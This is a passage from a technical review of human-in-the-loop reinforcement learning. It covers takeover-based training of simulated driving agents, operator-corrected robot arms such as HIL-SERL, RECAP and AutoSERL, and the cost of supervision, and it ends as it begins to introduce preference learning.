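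The cosine compares the directions of the agent's and the person's actions but ignores their strength. If the agent brakes at 10% and the person brakes hard, both actions point the same way and the penalty is zero. The proxy values still favour the harder braking, but the penalty doesn't help in this kind of emergency, where it should.

When Huang and colleagues removed the penalty from PE-RLHF, the share of test drives the agent completed fell from 85% to 32%. The drop is large, but they ran this comparison only once. Their earlier method, *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), also penalized the agent for disturbing the traffic behind it, for example by braking suddenly. This penalty can apply without a takeover, because a model of the following cars estimates the disturbance.

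### Forty people at a steering wheel

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, recruited 40 people, the largest group of human teachers in this line of work. The agent still received a reward, and the participants supervised its driving on a simulator with a real steering wheel and three monitors. The car had to overtake other vehicles without hitting them, the road edge or pedestrians. Participants took control by turning the wheel more than five degrees, and the agent got it back once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

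Their method, Hug-DRL, subtracts a penalty from the reward at the first step of each takeover. It also trains the agent to imitate the person, but only to the extent that the agent's critic rates the person's action above the agent's own. This imitation fades during training. With a fading factor of 0.99 per episode, for instance, the same advice would count about 37% as much after 100 episodes. This design is meant to protect the agent from bad teachers. As with the drones, though, the critic is least reliable early in training, when the person's advice counts most.

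The clearest result came from an experiment in which 15 people each guided an already trained agent for ten episodes, then let it drive alone for 20 more. Wu and colleagues compared Hug-DRL with two older methods that use the same kind of guidance.

| Method | Average reward with the person helping | Average reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Takeovers change both the critic and the policy, with a fixed weight | 1.06 | 0.76 |
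| Takeovers change only the critic | 1.03 | 0.19 |

The three methods looked the same while people were helping. A good supervisor can hide how little the agent has learned, so results from training sessions are a poor guide to how it will drive alone. The same problem affects another of the study's headline results. Hug-DRL's training episodes lasted 93 steps on average, compared with 44 for an agent without human help. Longer is better because a collision ends the episode, but people drove part of those 93 steps.

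Wu and colleagues also tested the agents alone in five new traffic scenarios. The Hug-DRL agent completed every drive, and the agent that had learned without people completed 84.6%. The agents trained with two older methods of using human guidance completed 65.3% and 76.9%, so that guidance apparently made them worse than no guidance. The percentages fit 26 drives per agent, which would put Hug-DRL four drives ahead of the unaided agent. That lead could be luck, but the ranking doesn't support the idea that takeovers help regardless of how the program uses them.

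Practice on the simulator probably mattered, although Wu and colleagues conclude that the method has no specific requirement for skill or experience. Agents trained by ten people who had practised earned an average reward of −0.21, compared with −0.48 for agents trained by ten people who hadn't. The reported p-value is 0.11, which would mean the difference is not statistically significant, but an ordinary t-test on the reported averages and standard deviations (0.14 and 0.17) gives about 0.001. This test assumes that the standard deviations measure differences between people.

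### A traffic model as a second teacher

Hug-DRL uses the agent's critic to determine how much to trust the person. For PE-RLHF (physics-enhanced reinforcement learning with human feedback), Huang and colleagues instead used an outside standard from traffic science, simple formulas for how cars follow one another and change lanes.

The car-following formula is the intelligent driver model:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

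Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed and s the gap to the car in front. The desired gap s\* grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing in:

s\* = s₀ + vT + v Δv / (2√(ab))

Huang and colleagues set the standstill gap s₀ to 10 metres, the time gap T to 1.5 seconds, the maximum acceleration a to 2 m/s² and the comfortable braking rate b to 5 m/s². For a car travelling at 10 m/s behind one travelling at 5 m/s, the desired gap is 10 + 15 + 7.9 = 32.9 metres. If the car's desired speed is 20 m/s and the actual gap is 30 metres, the model brakes gently, at about 0.5 m/s². With a gap of 15 metres, it brakes at nearly 8 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

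A second model, MOBIL, determines when the car changes lanes. It adds the acceleration the car would gain to a tenth of what the drivers behind would gain or lose. If the total is above 0.2 m/s², the car changes lanes. For example, if the car would gain 0.5 m/s² and a follower would lose 2 m/s², the total is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 m/s², so the car changes lanes.

PE-RLHF uses this pair of models only during a takeover, which the person initiates. The program estimates the value of the person's action and of the models' action, and carries out the person's only if its estimated value is at least 0.5 higher. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a roadblock. The traffic models tend to get stuck behind fixed obstacles, so when the person swerves left, the program carries out that action. If the person then oversteers towards the edge of the road, the program switches to the models' action. The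 agent learns from whichever action the program chose.

The program makes these comparisons using value estimates, which it gets from a skilled human driver or a trained agent in a warm-up phase before the main training. The formula for these estimates includes a reward, so comparing the agent's two teachers requires a reward even though the agent learns from takeovers without one.

### What the safety floor guarantees

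Huang and colleagues prove that the expected return from choosing between the two teachers is at least as high as the return from the traffic models alone. The basic idea is sound. Suppose the models' action is always worth 2, and the person's is worth 3 in half of all situations and 0 in the rest. The models average 2 and the person averages 1.5. Someone who always picks the better action gets 3 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 2.5. (The theorem puts the result as equal to the better of the two teachers, but as the example shows, it can be higher than both.)

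The proof assumes that the program can identify the better action. In practice it averages several neural networks' estimates, which can be wrong in situations that the warm-up didn't cover. The estimates also assume that an expert drives from then on. An expert might safely squeeze between two lorries and brake hard on the other side, but starting that manoeuvre is dangerous if an amateur or a half-trained agent has to finish it.

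The floor also applies to return, which is an imperfect measure of safety. In MetaDrive, the simulator that Huang and colleagues used, a car earns reward for making progress, driving fast and reaching its destination. The simulator counts collisions separately, so a policy could earn a higher return than the traffic models and still crash more often.

The theorem covers the choice between the person and the traffic models during takeovers. Its biggest gap is that it doesn't cover the agent's own driving, which happens between takeovers and all the time after training. If the agent copied the person and the models perfectly, it would have the same guaranteed minimum performance. But the proof doesn't bound how badly the agent can copy them, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that the trained agent will always match the traffic models.

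### PE-RLHF with experienced and amateur mentors

Huang and colleagues compared mentors who had spent at least 20 hours in MetaDrive with amateurs who had spent less than one hour. They don't say how many people were in each group. The mentors also differed in whether they held both Chinese and American "passports" (presumably driving licences) or only American ones. The simulator records one violation for every time step in which the car is in a collision.

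| Method and mentor | Steps under human takeover | Violations in training | Test drives completed | Violations per test drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic models alone | none | – | 31% | 0.49 |
| HACO, amateur | 48% | 165.5 | 75% | 1.88 |
| HACO, experienced | 31% | 36.6 | 82% | 1.45 |
| HAIM-DRL | 27% | 29.8 | 85% | 0.76 |
| PE-RLHF, amateur | 29% | 35.2 | 83% | 0.77 |
| PE-RLHF, experienced | 26% | 16.6 | 85% | 0.47 |

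PE-RLHF did better than HACO with both kinds of mentor, and the advantage was greater with amateurs. When Huang and colleagues removed the traffic models, the agent had 1.48 violations per test drive, about the same as HACO, so the models seem to account for most of the improvement in safety. HAIM-DRL completed as many drives as PE-RLHF, even though its experiment allowed only one error and the others allowed five.

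With amateur mentors, the trained agent had 0.77 violations per drive, compared with 0.49 for the traffic models, whose performance was supposed to be the minimum for the agent. The agent also drove much further, 176 metres on average against 109, so the rates per kilometre were similar, at about 4.4 violations for the agent and 4.5 for the models. The agent clearly outperformed the models on return (376 against 206) but did worse on violations per drive, the measure that Huang and colleagues use for safety.

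The floor is also low, since the traffic models finish fewer than a third of the drives. The human driver who recorded the demonstrations completed every drive, with 0.03 violations on average. The best PE-RLHF agent had a slightly higher return, 391 against 388, but it had about 16 times as many violations and failed to complete 15% of its drives.

Huang and colleagues report that people supplied 7,860 of the 30,000 training steps, and they present this small share as a sign of efficiency. That count can't include the 10,000-step warm-up, which a person drives throughout in the default version, so the true human total is probably nearer 18,000, about twice HACO's 9,210. The warm-up also calls for high-quality driving, so the method still needs a good teacher at the start, even though it is meant to cope with poor ones.

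When a person took over, the program chose between that person's action and one from the traffic models. With experienced mentors, it carried out the person's action in about 60% to 70% of takeovers throughout training. With amateurs, the share began at a similar level but dropped almost to zero after about 25,000 steps. By then, the amateurs were still noticing when something was wrong, but the traffic models were supplying nearly every correction.

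### An agent that asks for help

If people are more useful for judging than for driving, training could be designed around their judgments. Xue, An and Yan take this approach in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, with a method called AGSA. One agent learns the task and another, called the gate, learns when to call a person, so nobody has to watch the car between calls.

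When the gate asks for help, the person does three things:

1. They say whether the request was justified.
2. They take control for a fixed number of steps.
3. They say whether this stretch of their own driving was better than their previous one.

The program converts the comparisons into a reward and combines it with the verdicts on the requests. The gate learns from this combined reward, so it can account for what happens well after a request. The driving agent learns from a separate reward, never by copying the person. It gets −1 for the action just before each request and 0 for every other action, and the penalty spreads back to earlier actions as in ordinary Q-learning.

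This protects the driving agent from clumsy demonstrations, but it makes the gate the agent's only source of feedback. If the gate never triggered a takeover, every action would earn zero reward and the agent would learn nothing. The agent could also avoid the penalty by standing still, so the gate has to trigger a takeover when the car is stuck as well as when it is in danger.

Earlier gates used simpler rules. In *Uncertainty-Based Dynamic Weighted Experience Replay for Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tian, Kang and colleagues have the agent request human input whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold. They tested this on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, and assumed that the human always decides optimally. Xue and colleagues show the weakness of such rules with a simulated car that is pointing the wrong way. The agent has been in similar positions before,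 so its uncertainty is low and the gate does not request human input.

Xue and colleagues also prove that when the gate, the person and the agent work together, the return is at least that of the better driver minus 2ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest error anywhere in the learned reward. With γ at 0.99, as in their experiments, this subtracts 20,000 times ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a return above 100, so an error of 0.005 in a single situation is enough to push the lower bound to zero or below, where it guarantees nothing.

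### Simulated teachers and real students

Xue and colleagues tested how well AGSA works with poor teachers, using trained programs of low, medium and high skill as simulated experts. The task was to make simulated robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table compares AGSA with RLIF, a method in which the teacher decides when to take over and the agent gets a reward of −1 just before each takeover. A score of 100 roughly matches a reference expert.

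| Robot | Method | Low-skill teacher | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | AGSA | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Hopper | RLIF | 89 | 92 | 95 |
| Walker2d | AGSA | 114 | 109 | 129 |
| Walker2d | RLIF | 115 | 70 | 66 |
| HalfCheetah | AGSA | 83 | 89 | 90 |
| HalfCheetah | RLIF | 21 | 16 | 12 |

AGSA's scores hardly depend on the teacher's skill, and the low-skill teachers produced agents far better than themselves. But these teachers were only bad at moving, and they had the judgement of an oracle. Xue and colleagues simulated their preferences by comparing the true rewards of the two stretches, and took their verdicts on requests from a value function. They argue that people find it easier to compare two attempts than to make a good one. That is reasonable, but the simulation has this assumption built in, so it can't test it.

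The test with people used MetaDrive. The teachers were college students with little or no knowledge of the simulator. The researchers added random delays to the controls and sometimes sped up the simulation to make mistakes likely. They don't report how many students took part or compare students of different skill. The AGSA agent completed 40% of its test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF and 17% for proxy value propagation. AGSA involved students in 39.5% of the training steps, while the other two methods had them watching all the time.

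The trained agent was not clearly safer, though. It had a safety cost of 5.78 per drive, compared with 6.05 for proxy value propagation and 3.90 for RLIF. It also got further, and AGSA and RLIF had about the same safety cost relative to return. These figures are much worse than those for PE-RLHF in the same simulator, but the training was shorter, the teachers were less experienced and the controls were deliberately unreliable, so the comparison is weak evidence about the methods.

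It is also unclear what the students did. According to the paper's list of settings, each request gave the person control for four steps in every environment. At that rate, 7,900 steps of involvement would mean almost 2,000 requests, each with two questions to answer, yet no session lasted more than 30 minutes. Either the students drove for more than four steps at a time, or the training was spread over many sessions, or the program didn't always ask both questions.

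Afterwards, the students rated the methods from 1 to 5. For how much concentration each method demanded, they gave AGSA 1.6, proxy value propagation 4.5 and RLIF 4.7. They also gave the AGSA agent 4.5 for performing well "with little safety violations", although it failed 60% of its test drives. The students had seen the agent only in training, when they could take over, so their rating may have been quite accurate for what they saw. But anyone who relied on the agent because of that rating would have trusted it far too much.

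### From the simulator to the road

The experiments differ a good deal in who did the teaching and in what the researchers counted.

| Experiment | Teacher | Simulator | Safety of the trained agent | Human part in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 40 people across all experiments | Driving simulator with steering wheel | Completed all test drives | Steered for 15% or 25% of steps |
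| Huang and colleagues | People, number not stated | MetaDrive | Violations per drive: HACO 1.45, HAIM-DRL 0.76, PE-RLHF 0.47 | Took over for 26% to 31% of steps |
| Xue and colleagues, driving | Students, number not stated | MetaDrive | Safety cost per drive: proxy value propagation 6.05, AGSA 5.78 | Watched all steps, or involved in 39.5% with AGSA |
| Xue and colleagues, running | Trained programs | MuJoCo | Not reported | No people |
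| Tian and colleagues | Human operator, number not stated | Lunar Lander | Failed 9% of episodes | Guided 33% of early steps |

None of these experiments used a physical vehicle. Huang and colleagues chose a simulator because of the risk to people and leave road tests to future work. However, safety drivers already supervise test cars. Huang and colleagues cite 2023 figures for California, where Zoox's test cars covered 710,409 miles with a safety driver and Cruise's covered 583,624. In principle, every takeover on those miles could have been used to train an agent.

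Reaction time partly determines whether an agent would learn as well from such takeovers as from simulated ones, but neither Huang and colleagues nor Xue and colleagues report it. Their simulated cars were slow, with the best PE-RLHF agent averaging 22 km/h. At that speed, a car travels about 6 metres while a supervisor takes one second to react, compared with 31 metres at 110 km/h. The car's simulated sensor reaches 50 metres, which gives about 8 seconds of warning at 22 km/h and about 1.6 seconds at 110 km/h.

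A slow reaction also means that the program penalizes the wrong action. PE-RLHF's 30,000 steps took about an hour, or 0.12 seconds each, so a one-second delay is about eight steps. The program lowers the value of the action at the moment of the takeover, but the mistake came about eight steps earlier, and the agent may already have been correcting it. The lower value eventually spreads back to the mistake, but the agent needs more takeovers to learn which action was wrong.

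If the supervisor stops paying attention, the agent gets no correction. Huang and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the person is content, so the program can't distinguish a satisfied supervisor from one who is looking elsewhere. They suggest fatigue as one reason their amateurs' actions lost out to the traffic models towards the end of an hour's training, but they didn't measure fatigue or attention. The problem is likely to get worse as the agent improves, because the supervisor has to watch for longer between mistakes.

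Wu and colleagues tested a condition in which people watched only 30 of every 100 episodes, with the monitors off for the rest. Participants found this less tiring than continuous supervision, and final performance did not differ significantly between the two. In a simulator, a crash in an unwatched episode only restarts the drive, but on a road someone would have to watch the other 70 episodes too.

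AGSA has a similar difficulty. People don't have to keep watching, so they may not know what the traffic is doing when AGSA requests their help. A student who needs time can pause the simulation or decline the request, but a real car keeps moving in the meantime. Before using such a gate on a road, researchers would need to show that it requests help early enough for someone who has been looking away to take in the scene and act. The random control delays in the student experiment add some realism, but Xue and colleagues didn't vary them to test how much delay the method can tolerate.

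The rules for handing over control would also need to change. In Wu and colleagues' simulator, a driver who held the wheel still for 0.2 seconds gave control back to the agent, perhaps without noticing. With PE-RLHF, the program overrode even experienced mentors in 30% to 40% of takeovers. A safety driver who swerves to avoid a child needs to know that the car will swerve. A program that sometimes overrides the driver would have to be right nearly every time before the driver could sensibly rely on it.

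## Robot arms corrected by operators during training

A robot arm moving slowly on a bench can make mistakes more safely than a car on a road, so researchers have been able to train real arms with a real person correcting them. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a system called HIL-SERL to train arms to put memory cards into a motherboard, assemble a shelf and fit a timing belt over pulleys. The system needed one to six hours per task. This work tests expert input, but it has less to do with appropriate reliance because the finished robot works alone.

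### How the training works

HIL-SERL gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. To assign this reward automatically, the researchers first train a classifier, a neural network that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. An operator moves the arm through the task about ten times with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller with a cap that the user pushes and twists. The operator then marks about 200 images as successes and 1,000 as failures. This takes about five minutes. The resulting classifiers are generally more than 95% accurate.

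The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a memory buffer, and the arm starts practising. The agent chooses ten actions per second, while a separate controller limits how hard the arm can press, so that exploration doesn't break the parts. When the arm gets stuck or seems about to fail, the operator takes over with the SpaceMouse. The program stores the agent's steps in a second buffer and the operator's corrections in both buffers.

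Each update draws half its sample from each buffer. The memory-card agent took 32,000 steps in training. If 20 demonstrations contained 1,600 steps in total and nobody made any corrections, then by the end of training each demonstrated step would be sampled 20 times as often as one of the agent's own. Corrections also get extra weight because they also go into the demonstration buffer.

This is off-policy learning, meaning the agent can learn from actions its current policy didn't choose. The driving methods without a reward treat a takeover as a sign that the agent acted badly. In HIL-SERL, the value of a correction, like that of any other experience, depends on whether it leads to success, so the agent can end up doing the task differently from the operator.

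An agent trained with HIL-SERL can also end up faster than one that only imitates the operator. It took 4.8 seconds on average to insert a memory card, compared with 8.3 for the imitation agent. With a discount factor of 0.97 per step, success after 83 steps (8.3 seconds) is worth 0.08 at the start of the attempt, and success after 48 steps (4.8 seconds) is worth 0.23. Training therefore favors faster attempts even though nobody scores speed directly.

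Luo and colleagues found that the agent improves faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets it explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for a long stretch and finishing the task, because the agent's value estimates then become too high. For example, the agent overrates a bad position if the operator has always rescued the arm from it.

The operators intervened often and at length at first, then briefly, and had stopped by the end of training. But they decided when to step in and deliberately helped less as the agent improved, so the falling intervention rate partly reflects their choices. The tests without an operator are better evidence of what the agent had learned.

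### What the arms could do

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 attempts at each task in the table. The imitation agents copied human actions without using a reward.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success rate with imitation | Time per attempt with imitation | Time per attempt with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
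| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit the top panel of a shelf | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
| Assemble a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass an object from one arm to another | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |

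For most tasks, the imitation agent learned with HG-DAgger, a method in which an operator also takes over when the robot goes wrong. Luo and colleagues gave it as many training episodes as HIL-SERL and tried to match the number of interventions. This makes the comparison a good one, and the results suggest that learning from reward added a large benefit beyond the human help. But the operators presumably knew which method they were correcting, and matching the number of corrections doesn't ensure that they were equally good.

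The researchers tested what human help contributed by removing it on three tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the agent never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of attempts at the memory card, none at the dashboard and 100% at flipping the object. Corrections were therefore essential for the dashboard but unnecessary for the flip. The Jenga agent also had no corrections, because the whip moves too fast for a person to intervene usefully. It learned from 30 demonstrations, and a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

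A perfect score in 100 attempts is impressive, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the rate were 1%, there would be a 37% chance of no failures in 100 attempts. At 4.8 seconds each, an arm could insert 750 memory cards an hour, so a 1% failure rate would mean seven or eight failures an hour.

The tests also covered a narrow range of conditions. The starting position varied by a few centimetres on most tasks and not at all on three. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method in unstructured environments. They describe the robot's speed as superhuman, but they compare its times with those of imitation agents, and a person doing the task by hand might well be faster.

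### Who the operators were

Luo and colleagues don't identify the operators. According to their contributions note, three of the four authors ran experiments, so the operators had probably helped build the robot system themselves. They would have known how the program used each correction and why long takeovers were harmful. The volunteers who corrected the defence drones were mostly beginners, as a factory worker would be on their first day with a SpaceMouse.

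There is evidence that other researchers can get HIL-SERL to work. Liu and colleagues ran it on six tasks, and it succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts on each after between 6 and 70 minutes of training. They were proposing a competing method, so they had little reason to overstate HIL-SERL's results. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also uses HIL-SERL's public code as a baseline, on five tasks with a different robot arm. But these are also robotics laboratories, so the skill an ordinary operator would need is still unknown.

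### Physical Intelligence's robots

HIL-SERL trains a separate agent from scratch for every task. Later methods start from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) names two methods that fine-tune such models with human help, ConRFT and HAPO. The most ambitious results come from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model of the same name to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes.

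Their training method, RECAP, repeats three steps:

1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an expert operator correcting it, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The program uses these predictions to label actions as positive or negative, and the model learns to produce both kinds when given the matching label.

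Suppose the value function predicts that 400 steps remain. If the prediction falls to 300 after the robot takes 50 steps, the robot is 50 steps ahead of schedule. If the prediction rises to 420 instead, the robot is 70 steps behind. The program labels an action positive when the gain exceeds a threshold set for the task. In use, the robot always receives the positive label.

RECAP skips this test for corrections and always labels them positive. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also observe that intervening is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee corrections of consistent quality. In HIL-SERL, a clumsy correction that doesn't lead to success should end up with a low value, whereas RECAP teaches the model to repeat it.

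RECAP more than doubled the number of successful espressos and diverse laundry items per hour and roughly halved the failures. The success rate passed 90% on every task except diverse laundry. Amin and colleagues also report that the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes for actual packaging in a factory. These are the company's own figures, and raters working for the project judged success. The long runs show that the robot can work for hours, but they were demonstrations, not controlled trials.

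It's hard to tell how much the corrections contributed, because the main comparisons don't include the same task trained with and without them. Luo and colleagues made that comparison on a smaller scale. For box assembly, each of the two training rounds used 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with interventions, and the number of boxes per hour eventually doubled. For T-shirts and shorts, the company used no corrections in the two rounds, and output still rose by 50%. In another experiment without corrections, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded in 97% of attempts.

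*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to a different model, GR00T, for humanoid robots in shops and, like the original, treats every correction as good. This is evidence that others find the method worth using, but it isn't an independent test of Physical Intelligence's robots.

### Replacing the operator with one demonstration

Liu and colleagues built AutoSERL to remove the need for constant supervision. It replaces the live operator with rules based on a single recorded demonstration. They first worked out that HIL-SERL operators need to intervene when the arm hovers around one spot, moves away from the target because its value estimates are wrong, runs into an obstacle, or jams near the object.

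AutoSERL compares the arm's position with a window of points that slides along the recorded path. If the nearest point in the window is more than 2 cm away and isn't behind the arm, a motion planner moves the arm to within 5 mm of it. If the arm is near the object and advances less than 5 mm along the path in 20 steps, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. After a successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the program turns off all help for the rest of training.

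The table shows how long each system had to train before it succeeded in 50 out of 50 tests.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
| Insert a power plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Pull open a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

An earlier system without interventions, SERL, had 20 demonstrations and the same training time as AutoSERL. It succeeded in 20 of 50 trials on the USB plug, 6 of 50 on the correction tape and none on the other four tasks. Guidance during practice clearly improved results, but on these tasks it didn't have to come from a person watching at the time.

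The drone experiments left open whether a program could have made the volunteers' corrections. AutoSERL suggests that a program can do this for simple handling tasks. Someone still had to record the demonstration, choose the recovery points on it and decide in advance what counts as being stuck. The rules therefore still depend on human judgement, but people apply it once instead of hundreds of times.

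Poor automatic guidance can be worse than none. When Liu and colleagues removed the mechanism for freeing a jammed arm but kept the sliding window, the agent learned more slowly than SERL, apparently because the window kept leading it to places where it got stuck. When they left the interventions on throughout training on the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined. But a mediocre demonstration was enough when the agent followed it loosely. In one recording, inserting the power plug took 99 steps, and the agent trained on it needed 54.

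The tasks suit the method, since each involves one held object and one target, and the starting conditions never varied in the comparison with HIL-SERL. Liu and colleagues say that recovery from a single recording would not handle tasks that can go wrong in many ways. They don't describe the operator who corrected HIL-SERL, so its slower learning on the hanging tasks may be due as much to that person as to human correction in general.

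AutoSERL still needs someone to label successes by hand, presumably during training, since each attempt ends when the task succeeds. HIL-SERL uses a classifier for this. Combining that classifier with AutoSERL's automatic corrections could free the operator, at least on tasks where the robot can also reset the scene itself.

### Window installation in a simulator

Construction is a harder test of whether rules can replace an operator. A window can jam in its opening in many ways, and an experienced installer knows when to pull back, how far to pivot and when to try again. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach an agent this knowledge through demonstrations and takeovers modelled on HIL-SERL. A real operator taught the agent using a simulated robot, window and wall.

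The operator first recorded 50 demonstrations with a SpaceMouse. The agent did its initial training on these, then practised for a while without updating its policy. This gave the program data to adjust to before learning resumed. The agent then trained for three hours, and the same operator took over whenever the window seemed likely to jam beyond recovery. The agent planned a second of movement at a time, because freeing a window takes a sequence of movements and the reward comes only when the window is in place.

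The window had 2 mm of clearance on each side. In the easier experiment it started close to the opening, and in the harder one the robot had to pick it up from a random position on the ground. The agent reached a 95% success rate after about half an hour in the easier experiment and an hour and a half in the harder one. In both, it eventually seated the window every time without help.

Jin and colleagues report 12 minutes of "cumulative installer supervision" for the easier experiment and 15 for the harder one. These figures appear to count only the time when the operator had control. The operator also had to watch the agent between takeovers to spot a stalled insertion or a loose suction grip. If the operator watched for the full three hours, supervision took 12 to 15 times as long as reported.

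The simulator also gave the operator no sense of touch, whereas an installer on a building site can feel a window starting to bind. The operator relied on the same camera images and robot readings as the agent to decide when to intervene, so the agent could learn only the part of the skill that doesn't require touch. One person gave all the demonstrations and corrections, so the results don't show how much depends on that person's ability.

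Jin and colleagues say their results don't guarantee performance in the field. The simulator measures the window's position perfectly. On site, they say, cameras would have to estimate it, and further checks would have to cover the gap around the frame and whether the window had stopped moving. The simulated window is a rigid panel half a metre square, and the simulation leaves out the detailed physics of suction. A field trial would need to cover heavier and more fragile windows, real suction grips and openings that don't match the plans.

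The standard for success would also need to be stricter. The simulated window counts as straight if the cosine of its tilt is above 0.95, which allows a tilt of about 18 degrees. Across half a metre, that would put one edge nearly 16 cm further out than the other. The opening presumably keeps the window straighter than this, but a site inspector would still want a lower limit on tilt.

### What supervision costs

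Training the twelve agents in HIL-SERL took nearly 24 hours in total, and for much of that time someone had to watch the arm, reset the task or judge the result. The arm was often idle. The timing-belt agent took 108,000 steps at ten per second, which is three hours of movement in a six-hour training run. The other three hours went to computation, pauses and resets that a person did by hand, and better corrections would not reduce that time.

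Whether the training is worthwhile depends mostly on how long the robot will do the same job. Luo and colleagues propose HIL-SERL for factories that make many products in small numbers. But an arm could insert 500 memory cards in 40 minutes, less than half the time it took to train. For a batch of that size, the operator might as well insert the cards by hand. Training is much more worthwhile for a job that runs for months, or if training on earlier products shortens training on later ones, as Luo and colleagues hope.

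Physical Intelligence's method needs more human time per task. The two rounds of box assembly included 720 attempts with interventions. Amin and colleagues say their tasks take 5 to 15 minutes, so those attempts would take 60 hours even at five minutes each, not counting resets and labeling. However, one model can learn many tasks, so some of this time may be shared across them.

Fatigue is probably a real problem, but these studies offer little evidence of how large it is. Liu and colleagues give it as a reason to automate but don't measure it. HIL-SERL fell furthest behind AutoSERL on the correction tape and the spoon, which were also the two longest sessions. The operator may have tired, but it is equally possible that these tasks are awkward to do with a SpaceMouse. Comparing the same person's corrections in the first and last half hour would be a first step towards measuring fatigue.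 A one-second reaction time matters less in bench work than on a motorway, because bench work is slower.

The skill required of operators may turn out to be the larger burden. A good operator must be able to do the task through a controller, notice trouble early, and return control to the robot before the task is finished. After correcting the robot, most people would instinctively want to finish the task themselves.

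### Whether any of this is collaboration

Luo and colleagues want the intervention rate to fall to zero, and they test the robot without human help, so successful training leaves no joint work between people and robots to study. Even in the handover task, one robot arm passes an object to another. In some informal tests, people move the motherboard or force the gripper open, and the robot tries again. The robot has to recover from these disturbances, but it doesn't need to understand what the people want.

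AutoSERL further weakens the apparent connection between human teaching and collaboration. Agents trained by a person and agents trained by geometric rules both passed 50 out of 50 tests on the same tasks. If a human teacher makes a robot a better partner, these tests couldn't detect it. A robot could learn from thousands of corrections and still be hard to work beside, because it moves unpredictably or gives no sign that it's about to fail.

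Defenders of the approach can reply that the operator's job doesn't end with training. Someone has to clear up after failures, decide when the robot has become unreliable, and correct and retrain it when the product changes. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system still depends on people for labels, interventions and resets. They also intend robots to keep learning from their work after deployment, so the same person may both teach and use the robot for years.

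This fairly describes how such robots will probably be used, so human-in-the-loop training is more relevant to collaboration than a test of the finished robot suggests. But then how the operator and robot work together also needs testing. As with the drones, the published success rates and training times don't show whether operators step in at the right moments or whether they get more done with the robot than the robot does alone.

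Even small error rates could make the operator's job difficult. Suppose a factory uses HIL-SERL's success classifier to alert an operator when the robot fails. The robot inserts 1,000 memory cards in 80 minutes with a 1% failure rate, and the classifier is 97% accurate, as it was on test images for this task. It would flag nearly all of the 10 failures, but also about 30 good insertions. The operator would get an alarm every two minutes, three-quarters of them false, and might soon start ignoring alarms for real failures.

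## Ratings and preferences from scripted teachers and from people

To correct a robot arm, a person must be able to do the task through a controller. Choosing the better of two attempts, or rating one attempt as good or bad, takes much less skill. A program with access to the task's true reward can also act as a scripted teacher, producing these judgements instantly and in any quantity. Much of the evidence for learning from ratings and choices comes from scripted teachers, though a few studies have used both scripted teachers and people.

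### From choices to a reward

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) describe the usual procedure. The agent practises, the program picks pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the rater says which clip in each pair is better. A neural network called the reward model learns to assign a reward to every step, so that the rewards in a preferred clip add up to more than those in a rejected one. The agent then trains on these predicted rewards, which produces new behaviour for the rater to judge.

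Raters are inconsistent, so the program needs a formula that links their choices to rewards. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a case of what physicists call a Boltzmann distribution:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(βR_A) / [exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)]

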